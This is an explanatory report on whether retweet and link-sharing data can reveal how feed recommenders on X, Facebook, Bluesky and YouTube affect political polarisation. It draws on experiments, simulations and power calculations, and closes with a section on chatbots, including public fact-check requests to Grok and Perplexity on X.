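In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed real people's feeds from February 2023. The dataset contained each participant's recommended and chronological feeds from the same moment. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 people on the right with 188 similar people on the left.

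The researchers linked two participants whenever the same account appeared in both of their feeds, then scored how far these links joined people with the same politics, where 0 means no more than chance. The chronological feeds scored 0.15 and the recommended feeds 0.06, so people on the left and right saw a more similar set of accounts when the recommender was on. These scores can't be meaningfully compared directly with the modularity of retweet networks, which is on a different scale.

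The recommended feeds were more alike partly because they drew on fewer accounts, about 11,800 instead of 22,900. Elon Musk's account appeared in 179 participants' recommended feeds but only 94 chronological ones. Although exposure was less segregated, it was not more balanced, since right-leaning accounts became more visible to both Democrats and Republicans. These accounts apparently gained visibility because they posted more agitating material and received more attention from Musk.

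### How sharing data can mislead in both directions

The relation between exposure and sharing is simple to write down. Within any group of users,

cross-party retweets / same-party retweets = (cross-party posts seen / same-party posts seen) × (cross-party retweet rate / same-party retweet rate)

where each retweet rate is the share of the posts seen that users retweet. Sharing data reveal only the left side of the equation. Many combinations of exposure and willingness to share would give the same answer, as these invented cases show.

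| | Mixed feed, partisan sharing | Partisan feed, mixed sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Same-party posts seen | 50,000 | 95,000 |
| Cross-party posts seen | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Same-party posts retweeted | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| Cross-party posts retweeted | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50 |
| Same-party retweets | 1,000 | 190 |
| Cross-party retweets | 20 | 100 |
| Cross-party share of retweets | 2% | 34% |

An auditor would judge the users in the first case to be almost completely isolated from their opponents, although half the posts they see come from the other party. This is probably the more common error. In Conover and colleagues' data, opponents' tweets were common under shared hashtags, but people rarely retweeted them. The Google study also supports this.

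In the second case, the retweets look well mixed although 95% of the feed comes from the users' own party. This could happen if users are unusually likely to retweet the few cross-party posts they see, such as a politician criticising their own side or an old boast that now looks foolish. No study described here has found a case this extreme. The closest evidence is from Shore and colleagues, who found that the typical account posted links to more moderate sites than those in its feed.

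Comparing the same users before and after a change to the recommender would solve the problem if their willingness to share stayed the same, because any change in the retweet ratio would then reflect a change in exposure. But the change in the feed may also affect their willingness to share. In the earlier example of X's feed, 20,000 of 100,000 posts came from the other party and about 6% of retweets crossed party lines. If the recommender raised the other party's posts to a third of the feed, and this irritated users so much that they retweeted one in 400 of them instead of one in 200, the cross-party share of retweets would still be about 6%. An auditor could not detect the change in the feed from the retweet network.

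## What have experiments on feed algorithms found, and would sharing data have revealed it?

Experiments have found that changing a feed algorithm can shift people's political opinions and make them feel warmer or colder towards the other party. The effects are mostly small, and some of the largest experiments found none. Most of the effects would probably not have been visible in data on retweets and shared links. On Facebook, such data might even have made people look less polarised when their attitudes had not changed.

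A typical experiment assigns people to feeds at random, so a later difference between the groups' opinions is good evidence that the feed caused it. The studies mainly report survey answers and what people saw, so readers usually have to infer what an audit of the same users' sharing would have shown.

### Switching X's recommender on and off

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is especially useful to an auditor because it tested the recommender X was actually using, and the effects of switching it on as well as off. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after the experiment. The researchers paid each person to use either the recommender or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most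 of the time.

Before the study, 1,206 of the participants had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the recommender. About half of each group had to switch.

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to recommender | Stayed on recommender | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
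| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The difference between the first two columns is the effect of switching the recommender on. Priorities moved 4.7 percentage points towards issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and the other opinions moved to the right as well. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

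Switching the recommender on or off did not detectably change a measure combining affective polarisation with party loyalty, which moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations in either case. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) gives one explanation, that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

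The last two columns of the table are nearly the same, so switching the recommender off had no detectable effect on these opinions. This comparison included three times as many people as the other, so a reversal of the same size should have been easy to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The recommender showed users conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists, and some users followed them. If those users returned to the chronological feed, those accounts would still appear there.

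The evidence for the first part of this explanation comes from 556 people who had started on the chronological feed and let the researchers look up whom they followed. Those who switched to the recommender were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, though the confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 7.0. For the second part, the researchers used the browser extension to see what people's chronological feeds would have contained. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points (about 60%) higher for people who had switched to the recommender than for those who had not. Only a minority of participants ran the extension, so the size of this effect is uncertain too.

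The table also shows that, on all three opinions, people who had just spent seven weeks with the recommender ended up close to those who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the recommender had already influenced its regular users and that influence had lasted.

But the people in this sample who chose a chronological feed were older and more educated than those who didn't, and they used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control.

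Because of this asymmetry, an auditor who found no change in the weeks after a platform removed its recommender could not conclude that the recommender had never had an effect. Some of its influence might remain in the accounts people had followed.

Independent researchers praised the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), but warned against generalising from it. It covered active users in one country, and occasional users may respond less. It also lasted only seven weeks, so it can't show the effect of years of exposure. Sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán pointed out that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the results might be different today.

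Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist, thought the effect came from amplifying engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in this case, rather than from an ideological bias in the system. The same kind of recommender might push opinion to the left in another country or at another time, so an auditor should look for movement in either direction.

### Influence in one direction

The shift to the right on X may have widened the gap between the parties. When Gauthier and colleagues divided the sample by party, Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, and Democrats' views hardly changed. An equal shift on both sides would have left the gap unchanged. If this difference is real, ideological polarisation increased even though affective polarisation stayed the same. But the researchers caution that the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

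A segregation score would be a poor way to detect either kind of change. In this invented example, left-wing and right-wing users each make 1,000 retweets.

| | Before | Both groups shift right | Only the right shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing users' retweets of left-wing authors | 950 | 930 | 950 |
| Left-wing users' retweets of right-wing authors | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Right-wing users' retweets of right-wing authors | 950 | 970 | 970 |
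| Right-wing users' retweets of left-wing authors | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Cross-party share | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| E-I index | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.92 |
| Share of all retweets going to right-wing authors | 50% | 52% | 51% |

When both groups shift, left-wing users retweet the other side more and right-wing users retweet it less. The two changes cancel out, so the E-I index stays at −0.90. An auditor would notice the shift only in the last row, which measures direction. When only the right shifts, segregation rises slightly, but the 0.02 difference would be easy to mistake for noise.

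The feeds that Gauthier and colleagues saved suggest that something like this could happen in practice. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' feeds with the chronological feed and 9.3% with the recommender. For Republicans and independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from 47.0 percentage points to 44.9. If people had retweeted political posts in proportion to what they saw, the recommender would have made the retweet network very slightly less segregated as it moved opinion to the right.

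The result might differ for activists' posts, because the recommender favoured activists from each user's own side. An audit of retweets of activists could therefore have found rising segregation when an audit of all political retweets found none.

Shared news links would have revealed even less. The recommender cut posts by news organisations from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%. Posts by liberal outlets fell from 8.5% to 3.7% and posts by conservative outlets from 3.2% to 1.3%, so the balance between them hardly changed. An auditor comparing news sites would probably have found fewer links but no move to the right, because the extra conservative posts came from other kinds of account.

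Many participants would also have left few traces of any kind. Two-thirds used X every day, but only 53% posted at least once a week.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

The experiments that Meta, Facebook's owner, ran with academics during the 2020 US election are the main evidence that feeds have little effect on polarisation. The most relevant experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced how often people saw posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics. The reduction applied to all posts from these sources, not just political ones. The experiment involved 23,377 people and ran from late September to late December.

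Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. Most of the replacement posts came from sources that Facebook's software did not place clearly on either political side, and only a few came from the opposing side.

People's attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues examined eight outcomes, including affective polarisation and how extreme people's views were, and could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

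An auditor who looked only at sharing could easily have reached a different conclusion. Treated users engaged less with like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer of them. They were more likely to engage with each one they saw, but not by enough to make up the difference. For example, if the number of like-minded posts they saw fell by a third and their rate of engagement with them rose by a fifth, total engagement with those posts would still fall by about 20%. If public sharing followed the same pattern, an auditor would see people sharing less material from their own side and might conclude that the new feed had reduced polarisation.

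*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists two other Meta experiments from the same election that had no detectable effect on polarisation. One replaced the recommender with a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that this considerably changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement. The other kept reshared posts to a minimum. Both changes could have altered a segregation score just by reducing activity, since sparser networks tend to score higher. The second would probably have made the sharing network sparser directly, because people can't pass on a reshared post they never see.

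Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes because users had already followed the accounts that influenced them. This explanation works less well for the experiment on like-minded sources, because Facebook demoted posts from users' own friends, Pages and groups, so having followed them earlier didn't keep their posts near the top. Attitudes didn't change even though exposure changed substantially. Users may have formed their opinions long before, or a source's politics may matter less than what it posts.

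### More and less hostile posts

Some evidence suggests that the content of posts matters more. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how they felt about their own political group and the opposing one after reading individual tweets, some from Twitter's engagement-based feed and others from the chronological one. Tweets from the engagement-based feed tended to make people feel better about their own side and worse about the other. These were reactions to single tweets, though, and may not have lasted.

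Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effect of hostile posts over a longer period. Their browser extension intercepted X's recommended feed and sent it to a language model, which looked for eight features in each political post, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, opposition to cooperation between the parties and support for political violence. A post with at least four counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about 11% of what people saw during the first three days, when the feeds were unaltered.

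For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added hostile posts to other people's feeds. In July and August 2024, 1,256 people completed the study, 727 in the part that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the part that increased them. Each part had its own control group.

The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the other party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both results only just reached statistical significance, but they were in opposite directions, as we would expect if the posts caused them. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect is equal to at least three years of the usual change in American attitudes.

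Reducing hostile posts had an effect, while switching off X's recommender did not. These findings are compatible because the extension demoted hostile posts even from accounts the user followed, whereas a chronological feed still shows everything those accounts post.

The change in feeling would have been very hard to see in retweets. In the part of the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the control group reposted 0.74% of what they saw and the treated group 0.46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so these rates amount to about eight and five reposts per person in a week. Only about a third of the posts in the feeds were political, so an auditor would have had perhaps two or three political reposts from each person, too few to show whether someone had become slightly more willing to share the other side's posts.

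Those figures come from an early version of the paper. The journal *Science* published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in 2025. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. According to ScienceBlog, they also engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see, much as people did in the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. A sharing audit might therefore have picked up a drop in activity, but that wouldn't have shown that people felt warmer towards their opponents.

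An experiment on Bluesky gives the most direct evidence about sharing. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady, a social scientist, and colleagues built their own feeds for 2,000 Democrats and Republicans during the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. They assigned each person at random to one of three:

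- an engagement-based feed like those of the large platforms
- a chronological feed
- a feed that limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters

The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but the users' own posts, likes and shares did not change significantly.

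An audit of these users' reposts would therefore probably have found nothing, although the algorithm had changed what they saw and how they perceived other people. The rise in perceived hostility doesn't show that users themselves came to dislike the other party more. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the result may not apply to a more evenly divided platform.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

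The broadest experiment so far changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Stray and colleagues held a competition for algorithms that might improve political life, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested all five on 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension that could reorder, remove and add posts.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The difference between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. Stray and colleagues note that this difference has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over the long run, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

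This is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation was one of three that reached statistical significance. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a fair chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. But the estimates for all five algorithms showed less polarisation, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing participants' phone feeds as well might have a larger effect.

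The Meta experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could have had an effect this small, 0.027 standard deviations, and still produced a null result. It ruled out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which are over four times as large.

Two of the five algorithms had statistically significant effects individually, and they would probably have looked very different in sharing data. One added posts from 95 reliable news organisations with a range of political leanings, which made up as much as 15% of the feed, and reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations. If people had shared these posts, left and right would have linked to more of the same news sites, so source divergence would have fallen.

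The other algorithm promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as the first. But it ranked posts by their tone, not by who wrote them or which sites they linked to. A conservative might have seen calmer posts by the same conservatives as before, in which case neither a retweet network nor a comparison of news sites would have shown any difference.

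Conversely, a third algorithm could have reduced segregation in the retweet network, but its effect on polarisation was not statistically significant. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Of the five algorithms, it seems the most likely to get both sides retweeting the same authors.

These are only predictions, but the researchers have the data to test them. Their extension recorded the 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. The first results focus on survey answers and time spent on each platform. Comparing each participant's shares with their survey answers would show whether a sharing audit can detect a real change in affective polarisation.

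### What these experiments leave out

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while almost everyone else's stayed the same. When a platform changes the feed for all its users, politicians, journalists and other prominent users may write different posts because different kinds of posts succeed. Milli and colleagues point out that Meta's experiments could not measure this indirect influence. Stray and colleagues expect it to strengthen the effect of their algorithms, since rewarding constructive posts should lead people to write more of them.

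Data on what people share across a whole platform would include these indirect effects, which is an advantage over an experiment on individual users. But when everyone's feed changes at once, no group remains on the old feed for comparison.

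## Could public data alone show that a recommender caused the change?

Public data alone could rarely show that a recommender caused a change in what people share. An outsider could make a good case if the platform updated its recommender on a known date, sharing changed sharply at the same time, and similar material that the update didn't cover showed no such change. They couldn't distinguish a small or gradual effect from ordinary variation in sharing.

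### A recommender that learns from its users

A recommender chooses posts partly based on what a user has responded to before, and those posts affect what the user responds to next. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) calls this a closed feedback loop and argues that it is especially strong on social media, where the audience also writes the posts and new ones appear quickly.

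An invented example shows why the loop makes causes hard to separate. A user retweets one in 50 of the posts she sees from her own party and one in 100 from the other party. Her feed starts out evenly split between the two parties. Each week, the recommender sets the feed's party mix to match that of her retweets from the week before.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
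| Own party's share of her feed | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Own party's share of her retweets | 67% | 80% | 89% | 94% |

The recommender caused the rise, in the sense that her preferred party's share of her retweets would have stayed at 67% if her feed had stayed evenly mixed. But the rise also depended on her initial preference, because her feed would never have changed if she had been equally willing to retweet both parties.

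An outsider can see only the bottom row. The same figures would appear if the feed stayed evenly mixed and she went from being twice as willing to retweet her own party as the other party in the first week to 16 times as willing in the fourth.

Auditors can rarely isolate a recommender's effect by comparing its users with similar people who have no recommender, because a platform usually gives everyone the same system at once. A minority of users on X choose the chronological feed, but they are not typical users, and they still read posts by people who have learned what the recommender promotes.

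### Different recommenders, similar networks

In a simulation, researchers can create the missing comparison by running the same artificial society with different recommenders. Zhao and colleagues did this with 500 simulated people, each of whom has an opinion between −1 and 1 and follows about 15 others. At each step:

1. Everyone sees posts from the people they follow, plus up to ten recommended posts.
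2. They ignore posts that differ from their own opinion by 0.45 or more, and move part of the way towards the average of the rest.
3. Some people unfollow an account they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.
4. Each person either posts their own opinion or reposts something they agree with.

One recommender chooses posts at random. Another chooses recent posts from accounts that share many connections with the user, and a third chooses the posts closest to the user's opinion.

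Even with random recommendations, the network could segregate either before or after opinions split. The order depended on how quickly people changed their minds compared with how readily they unfollowed others. When Zhao and colleagues slowed opinion change tenfold and kept the rate of unfollowing the same, the network segregated before opinions split instead of after. An auditor who sees retweets separate before opinions do therefore cannot conclude that a recommender was responsible.

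The choice of recommender mattered in some conditions. When opinion change and unfollowing were about equally strong, recommending like-minded posts made segregation more likely to come first. Recommending accounts with shared connections produced 60% more closed triangles (where one person follows two others, one of whom follows the other) than random recommendations did, but the other overall measures hardly differed. The researchers could attribute the extra triangles to the recommender because they had also run a version with random recommendations, which nobody has for X.

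Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, used a simpler model of 100 people split evenly between two opinions. At each step, one person chosen at random either copies a neighbour's opinion or replaces one of their links with a link to someone who agrees with them. The new contact can be anyone in the network under one rule, but has to be a friend of a friend under the other, like the suggestions on Facebook or LinkedIn.

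Both rules led to networks in which people were linked almost entirely to others who agreed with them, so a score based on the share of like-minded links would not show which rule was used. Free choice tended to produce two large groups, while friend-of-a-friend suggestions produced many small ones. But the size of the groups also depended on the starting network. Under the friend-of-a-friend rule, a typical group contained about 8% of the population if the starting network was highly clustered, and at least twice that if it was not. To infer the rule from the groups, an auditor would need to know what the starting network looked like.

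Veider and colleagues also tried the extreme case in which people replace links but never copy an opinion. The network still separated into like-minded groups in at least 91% of runs with friend-of-a-friend suggestions. In the opposite case, people copy opinions but keep all their links, and everyone comes to agree. The share of like-minded links reaches 100% whether the links or the opinions change. A high score on the segregation measure in Zhao and colleagues' model can also mean that everyone agrees.

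Both models leave out most of politics. Zhao and colleagues put all opinion on a single line, while Veider and colleagues allow only two opinions and assume that everyone behaves alike. Neither team fitted its model to data from a real platform, so the results don't show how often these patterns occur. Still, if different causes can produce the same pattern even in societies this simple, an auditor needs more evidence than the pattern to show that a recommender caused it.

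### The jump in engagement with Elon Musk's posts

Timing can provide further evidence. If sharing had been steady for months and changed on the day a platform altered its recommender, we would have some reason to suspect that the recommender was the cause.

Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found a sudden change of this kind on X. They tracked engagement with Musk's account and other prominent political accounts, including those of Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson, from 1 January to 25 October 2024. Engagement jumped in mid-July, and Musk's rose the most.

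| | Musk's posts | Other accounts' posts | Musk's extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

The last column gives the ratio of the two increases. Musk's view count grew to 2.38 times its earlier level and the other accounts' grew to 1.57 times theirs, so the ratio is 2.38/1.57, or 1.52. This simple difference-in-differences in relative terms removes the effect of anything that raised engagement with all political accounts by the same proportion.

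Musk's advantage was larger in views than in retweets or likes. This could be because X began showing his posts to many people who weren't especially interested in them, or because curious people started looking up his account on their own. People had good reason to be curious, since the jump came after 13 July, when a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump within hours. Joe Biden left the race eight days later.

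Graham and Andrejevic note that in 2023 Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers promote his posts after one by Biden did better during the Super Bowl. That makes a deliberate boost in 2024 more plausible, but it isn't evidence that one happened. They say nobody can be sure without access to X's internal workings.

The comparison accounts compete with Musk for space in the same feeds, so a boost for his posts could have reduced their views. The difference between Musk's increase and theirs would then overstate how much he gained.

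The break therefore shows that attention to Musk's posts rose suddenly, and by more than attention to the other accounts did. It does not prove that X changed its recommender. Even if X admitted to the change, that would not show that it had polarised anyone, because Musk's posts might have reached more people in both parties, as happened with the right-leaning accounts that Efstratiou and colleagues studied.

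### Finding something the recommender did not change

Comparing two platforms can help rule out the news as an explanation. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that total shares of local Republican parties' Facebook posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. Facebook had changed its algorithm in 2018 to favour posts from friends and family. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022), engagement with the Republican pages had risen significantly by that autumn, but only on Facebook. A national news story should have affected Twitter as well.

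Reuning and colleagues still say only that the algorithm "seems possible" as the cause. The increase came several months after Facebook announced the change, so something else could have caused it. For example, Republican activists might have become more active on Facebook in particular.

Researchers can also compare different material on the same platforms. On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would stop recommending videos that might misinform people in harmful ways, but would not delete them. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) studied this change by counting links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit for about four months before and after the announcement. They used videos from mainstream news channels as the comparison.

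The study used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and checks whether later figures depart from it, either with a sudden jump or a new slope. Links to known conspiracy videos began to decline on both platforms, while links to mainstream news increased. But Reddit users also began sharing more videos from channels that specialised in conspiracies, so it isn't clear that the policy reduced the sharing of conspiracy videos overall.

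Comparing averages from before and after the announcement would have been misleading. The share of tweets that linked to YouTube was about a third lower afterwards, but part of that was an existing decline, and part was a sharp drop on 1 February, when YouTube removed a feature that automatically posted creators' activity to Twitter. An auditor who didn't know about this feature could easily have blamed the recommender, which had changed a week earlier.

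The announcement date was also a poor guide to when the recommendations changed. Buntain and colleagues cite a report in which videos from a set of politically extreme channels made up 7.8% of YouTube's recommendations in the first two weeks of February and 0.4% in the two weeks after 15 February. Recommendations of conspiracy videos did not reach their lowest point until May. Researchers knew these dates from recording the recommendations, not from the sharing data.

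The most convincing public evidence of a feed effect comes from Facebook, where the change was very large. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 7.9 billion reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was deliberately showing people less news and political content. Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as Walmart's and the National Football League's, rose by 78%. The news organisations had not posted less, and neither Facebook's user numbers nor general news consumption had fallen.

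Reactions to news increased again after Meta ended the policy in January 2025, which also supports the explanation. However, the recovery began around the presidential election, and elections also raise reactions to news.

The timing alone would have been weak evidence. Talaga and colleagues found 11 points at which reactions to news changed significantly, and they list 399 policy announcements by the company between 2016 and early 2025. If the announcements had been evenly spaced, they would have come about every eight days, so any change would have fallen within about four days of one. The contrast with the non-news pages is much more persuasive.

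An auditor measuring political segregation has no equally good comparison. Researchers can use Walmart's posts to check whether Facebook users reacted less to everything, but those posts have no cross-party retweets of political material. If the recommender handles all political posts, it may have affected all political sharing on the platform.

### How large would the effect have to be?

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose 10% of political retweets cross party lines and the recommender influences 40% of all retweets. If a change to the recommender lowers the cross-party share by one percentage point among the retweets it influences and the rest stay the same, the overall share falls by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points, to 9.6%.

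If the million retweets were independent, the standard error would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000,000), or 0.03 percentage points. The fall is 13 times as large, so it would be easy to detect under that assumption.

But that standard error covers only the luck of which retweets enter the sample. It doesn't allow for the cross-party share itself rising and falling with the news. Suppose news events move the weekly figure with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so that it lies between 8.5% and 11.5% in about two weeks out of three. If the auditor compares 12 weeks before the change with 12 weeks after it, the standard error of the difference is

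1.5 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 0.61 points

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a study would usually detect. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% chance of detection, it is about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.7 points here. The true fall of 0.4 points is less than a quarter of that, so the auditor would have only about a 10% chance of detecting it.

Collecting ten million retweets a week instead of one million would not help. It would reduce the sampling error from 0.03 to 0.01 points, but the standard error of the comparison would still be 0.61 because the auditor would still have only 24 weeks of news. More weeks would help, but the auditor would need an impractical number of them unless the weekly figure varies very little.

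| Standard deviation of the weekly share | Minimum detectable effect with 12 weeks on each side | Weeks needed on each side to detect 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 points | 0.4 points | 12 |
| 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 25 |
| 1 point | 1.1 points | 98 |
| 1.5 points | 1.7 points | 221 |

In the last row, the auditor would need more than eight years of data in total. The users, the parties and the recommender would all have changed many times in that time.

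The answer depends heavily on the assumed 1.5 points, and the studies that come closest to measuring this variation do not report a standard deviation. *Echo Chambers and Segregation in Social Networks* (2020) does show that a similar figure can be calculated daily. It tracked the share of partisan retweets that stayed within a party, using about 5 million retweet links from the month before the 2020 American election. That period is too short and too unusual to show how much the share normally varies.

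The true variation could be well below 1.5 points. In *The Effect of Collective Attention on Controversial Debates on Social Media*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017) built daily retweet networks for four disputed American topics, including abortion and gun control. Nearly all retweets stayed within one side, and this share didn't change significantly when a news event brought in more users. That makes it a steadier measure than the random walk controversy score, which rose on busy days. But variation may be greater across politics as a whole than within a single topic, because the mix of topics changes from week to week.

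Elections can change polarisation in ways that look like a recommender's effect. For most elections in Garimella and Weber's weekly data, the hashtags used by left and right differed most around the vote and least in the period afterwards. *Ideological and Temporal Components of Network Polarization in Online Political Participatory Media* (2015) found a similar pattern in politicians' likes, which were most divided along party lines during campaigns and less divided soon after the vote. If a platform changed its recommender on election day, comparing the 12 weeks before and after would probably show less division afterwards even if the change had no effect.

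### Weeks that resemble each other

The calculation also assumes that each week is independent of the one before, but big stories last longer than a week, so several of the 24 weeks may reflect the same story. If half of any departure from the average carries over into the following week, and the standard deviation is still 1.5 points, the standard error rises from 0.61 to 0.97 points and the minimum detectable effect from 1.7 to 2.7 points.

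Real data can be far more persistent. Talaga and colleagues estimated that when weekly Facebook reactions departed from their usual level, about 98.5% of the departure carried over to the next week. Cross-party shares may be less persistent than reaction counts. But if they are as persistent, their level could drift for months with no change to the feed, and an auditor who measured the variation over only 12 weeks would greatly underestimate it.

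A comparison platform can remove some of this noise. If news moves the cross-party share on a second platform by the same amount, and the two weekly figures have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the gap between them is 1.5 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.67 points. If the weeks are independent, the minimum detectable effect drops to about 0.8 points, which is still twice the fall in the example. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting the second platform's figure adds more noise than it removes.

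### Changes large enough to see

Some changes would be large enough to detect without a comparison platform. With independent weeks and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the recommender in the example would have to cut the cross-party share from 10% to about 5.7% among the retweets it influences for the change to be detectable. A platform might cause a drop that large if it suddenly stopped recommending posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. The hypothetical fall in cross-party retweets on X described earlier, from 6% to 3%, would also be detectable if it lasted 12 weeks, but detecting it wouldn't rule out the other explanations.

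A sudden change is easier to attribute to a new feed than a gradual one, because the news and the audience have less time to change too. But a recommender's influence may build slowly, as people follow more of the accounts it shows them. In public data, that would look much like the slow rise in polarisation that Garimella and Weber found between 2009 and 2016, which has several other possible explanations.

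## Do chatbots leave a trace in public sharing, and do they send partisans to different sources?

Most conversations with chatbots leave no trace in public sharing data. The main exception is on X, where people publicly ask two chatbots for fact-checks, but these requests come from a small part of the chatbot audience and reveal little about which news sites that audience reads. Researchers therefore have to question the chatbots to find out whether they send left-wing and right-wing users to different sources. In tests with strongly partisan simulated users, chatbots recommended different outlets to each side, but the study closest to ordinary use found no substantial difference in sources.

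### Why conversations are hard to see

The New Republic describes a California Democrat, Robert Siebelink, whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded the ballot to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and asked which candidates fitted his values. Half an hour later he had narrowed his choice to two Democrats and talked through his strategy. The chatbot may well have affected his vote, but the conversation would not appear in any retweet network or list of shared links.

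When an answer cites news sites, people often have no need to visit them. Brookings cites research showing that people are less likely to click on links when a search gives them an AI-generated summary. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 60% of Americans say they read AI summaries of search results, while about 10% say they get news from chatbots.

Chatbots could also reduce the number of links people share. Someone who used to read three articles a week and post one might now ask a chatbot about the news and post nothing. In sharing data, this person would seem to have lost interest in politics.

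### Fact-check requests on X

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is unusual because it also answers in public. When a user tags @grok in a reply to a post, the answer appears beneath that reply, usually within minutes. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar account on X. Researchers can collect the requests and the answers.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. A later version of the paper gives the number of requests as 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*.

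People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Renault and colleagues found the opposite for Perplexity. By 2024, Republicans were posting more on X than Democrats, which might explain who used Grok but not Perplexity. People therefore seem to choose between the bots partly along party lines. Their choice can affect what they are told, because the bots' verdicts agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and in 13.6% of cases one bot rated a claim true and the other false.

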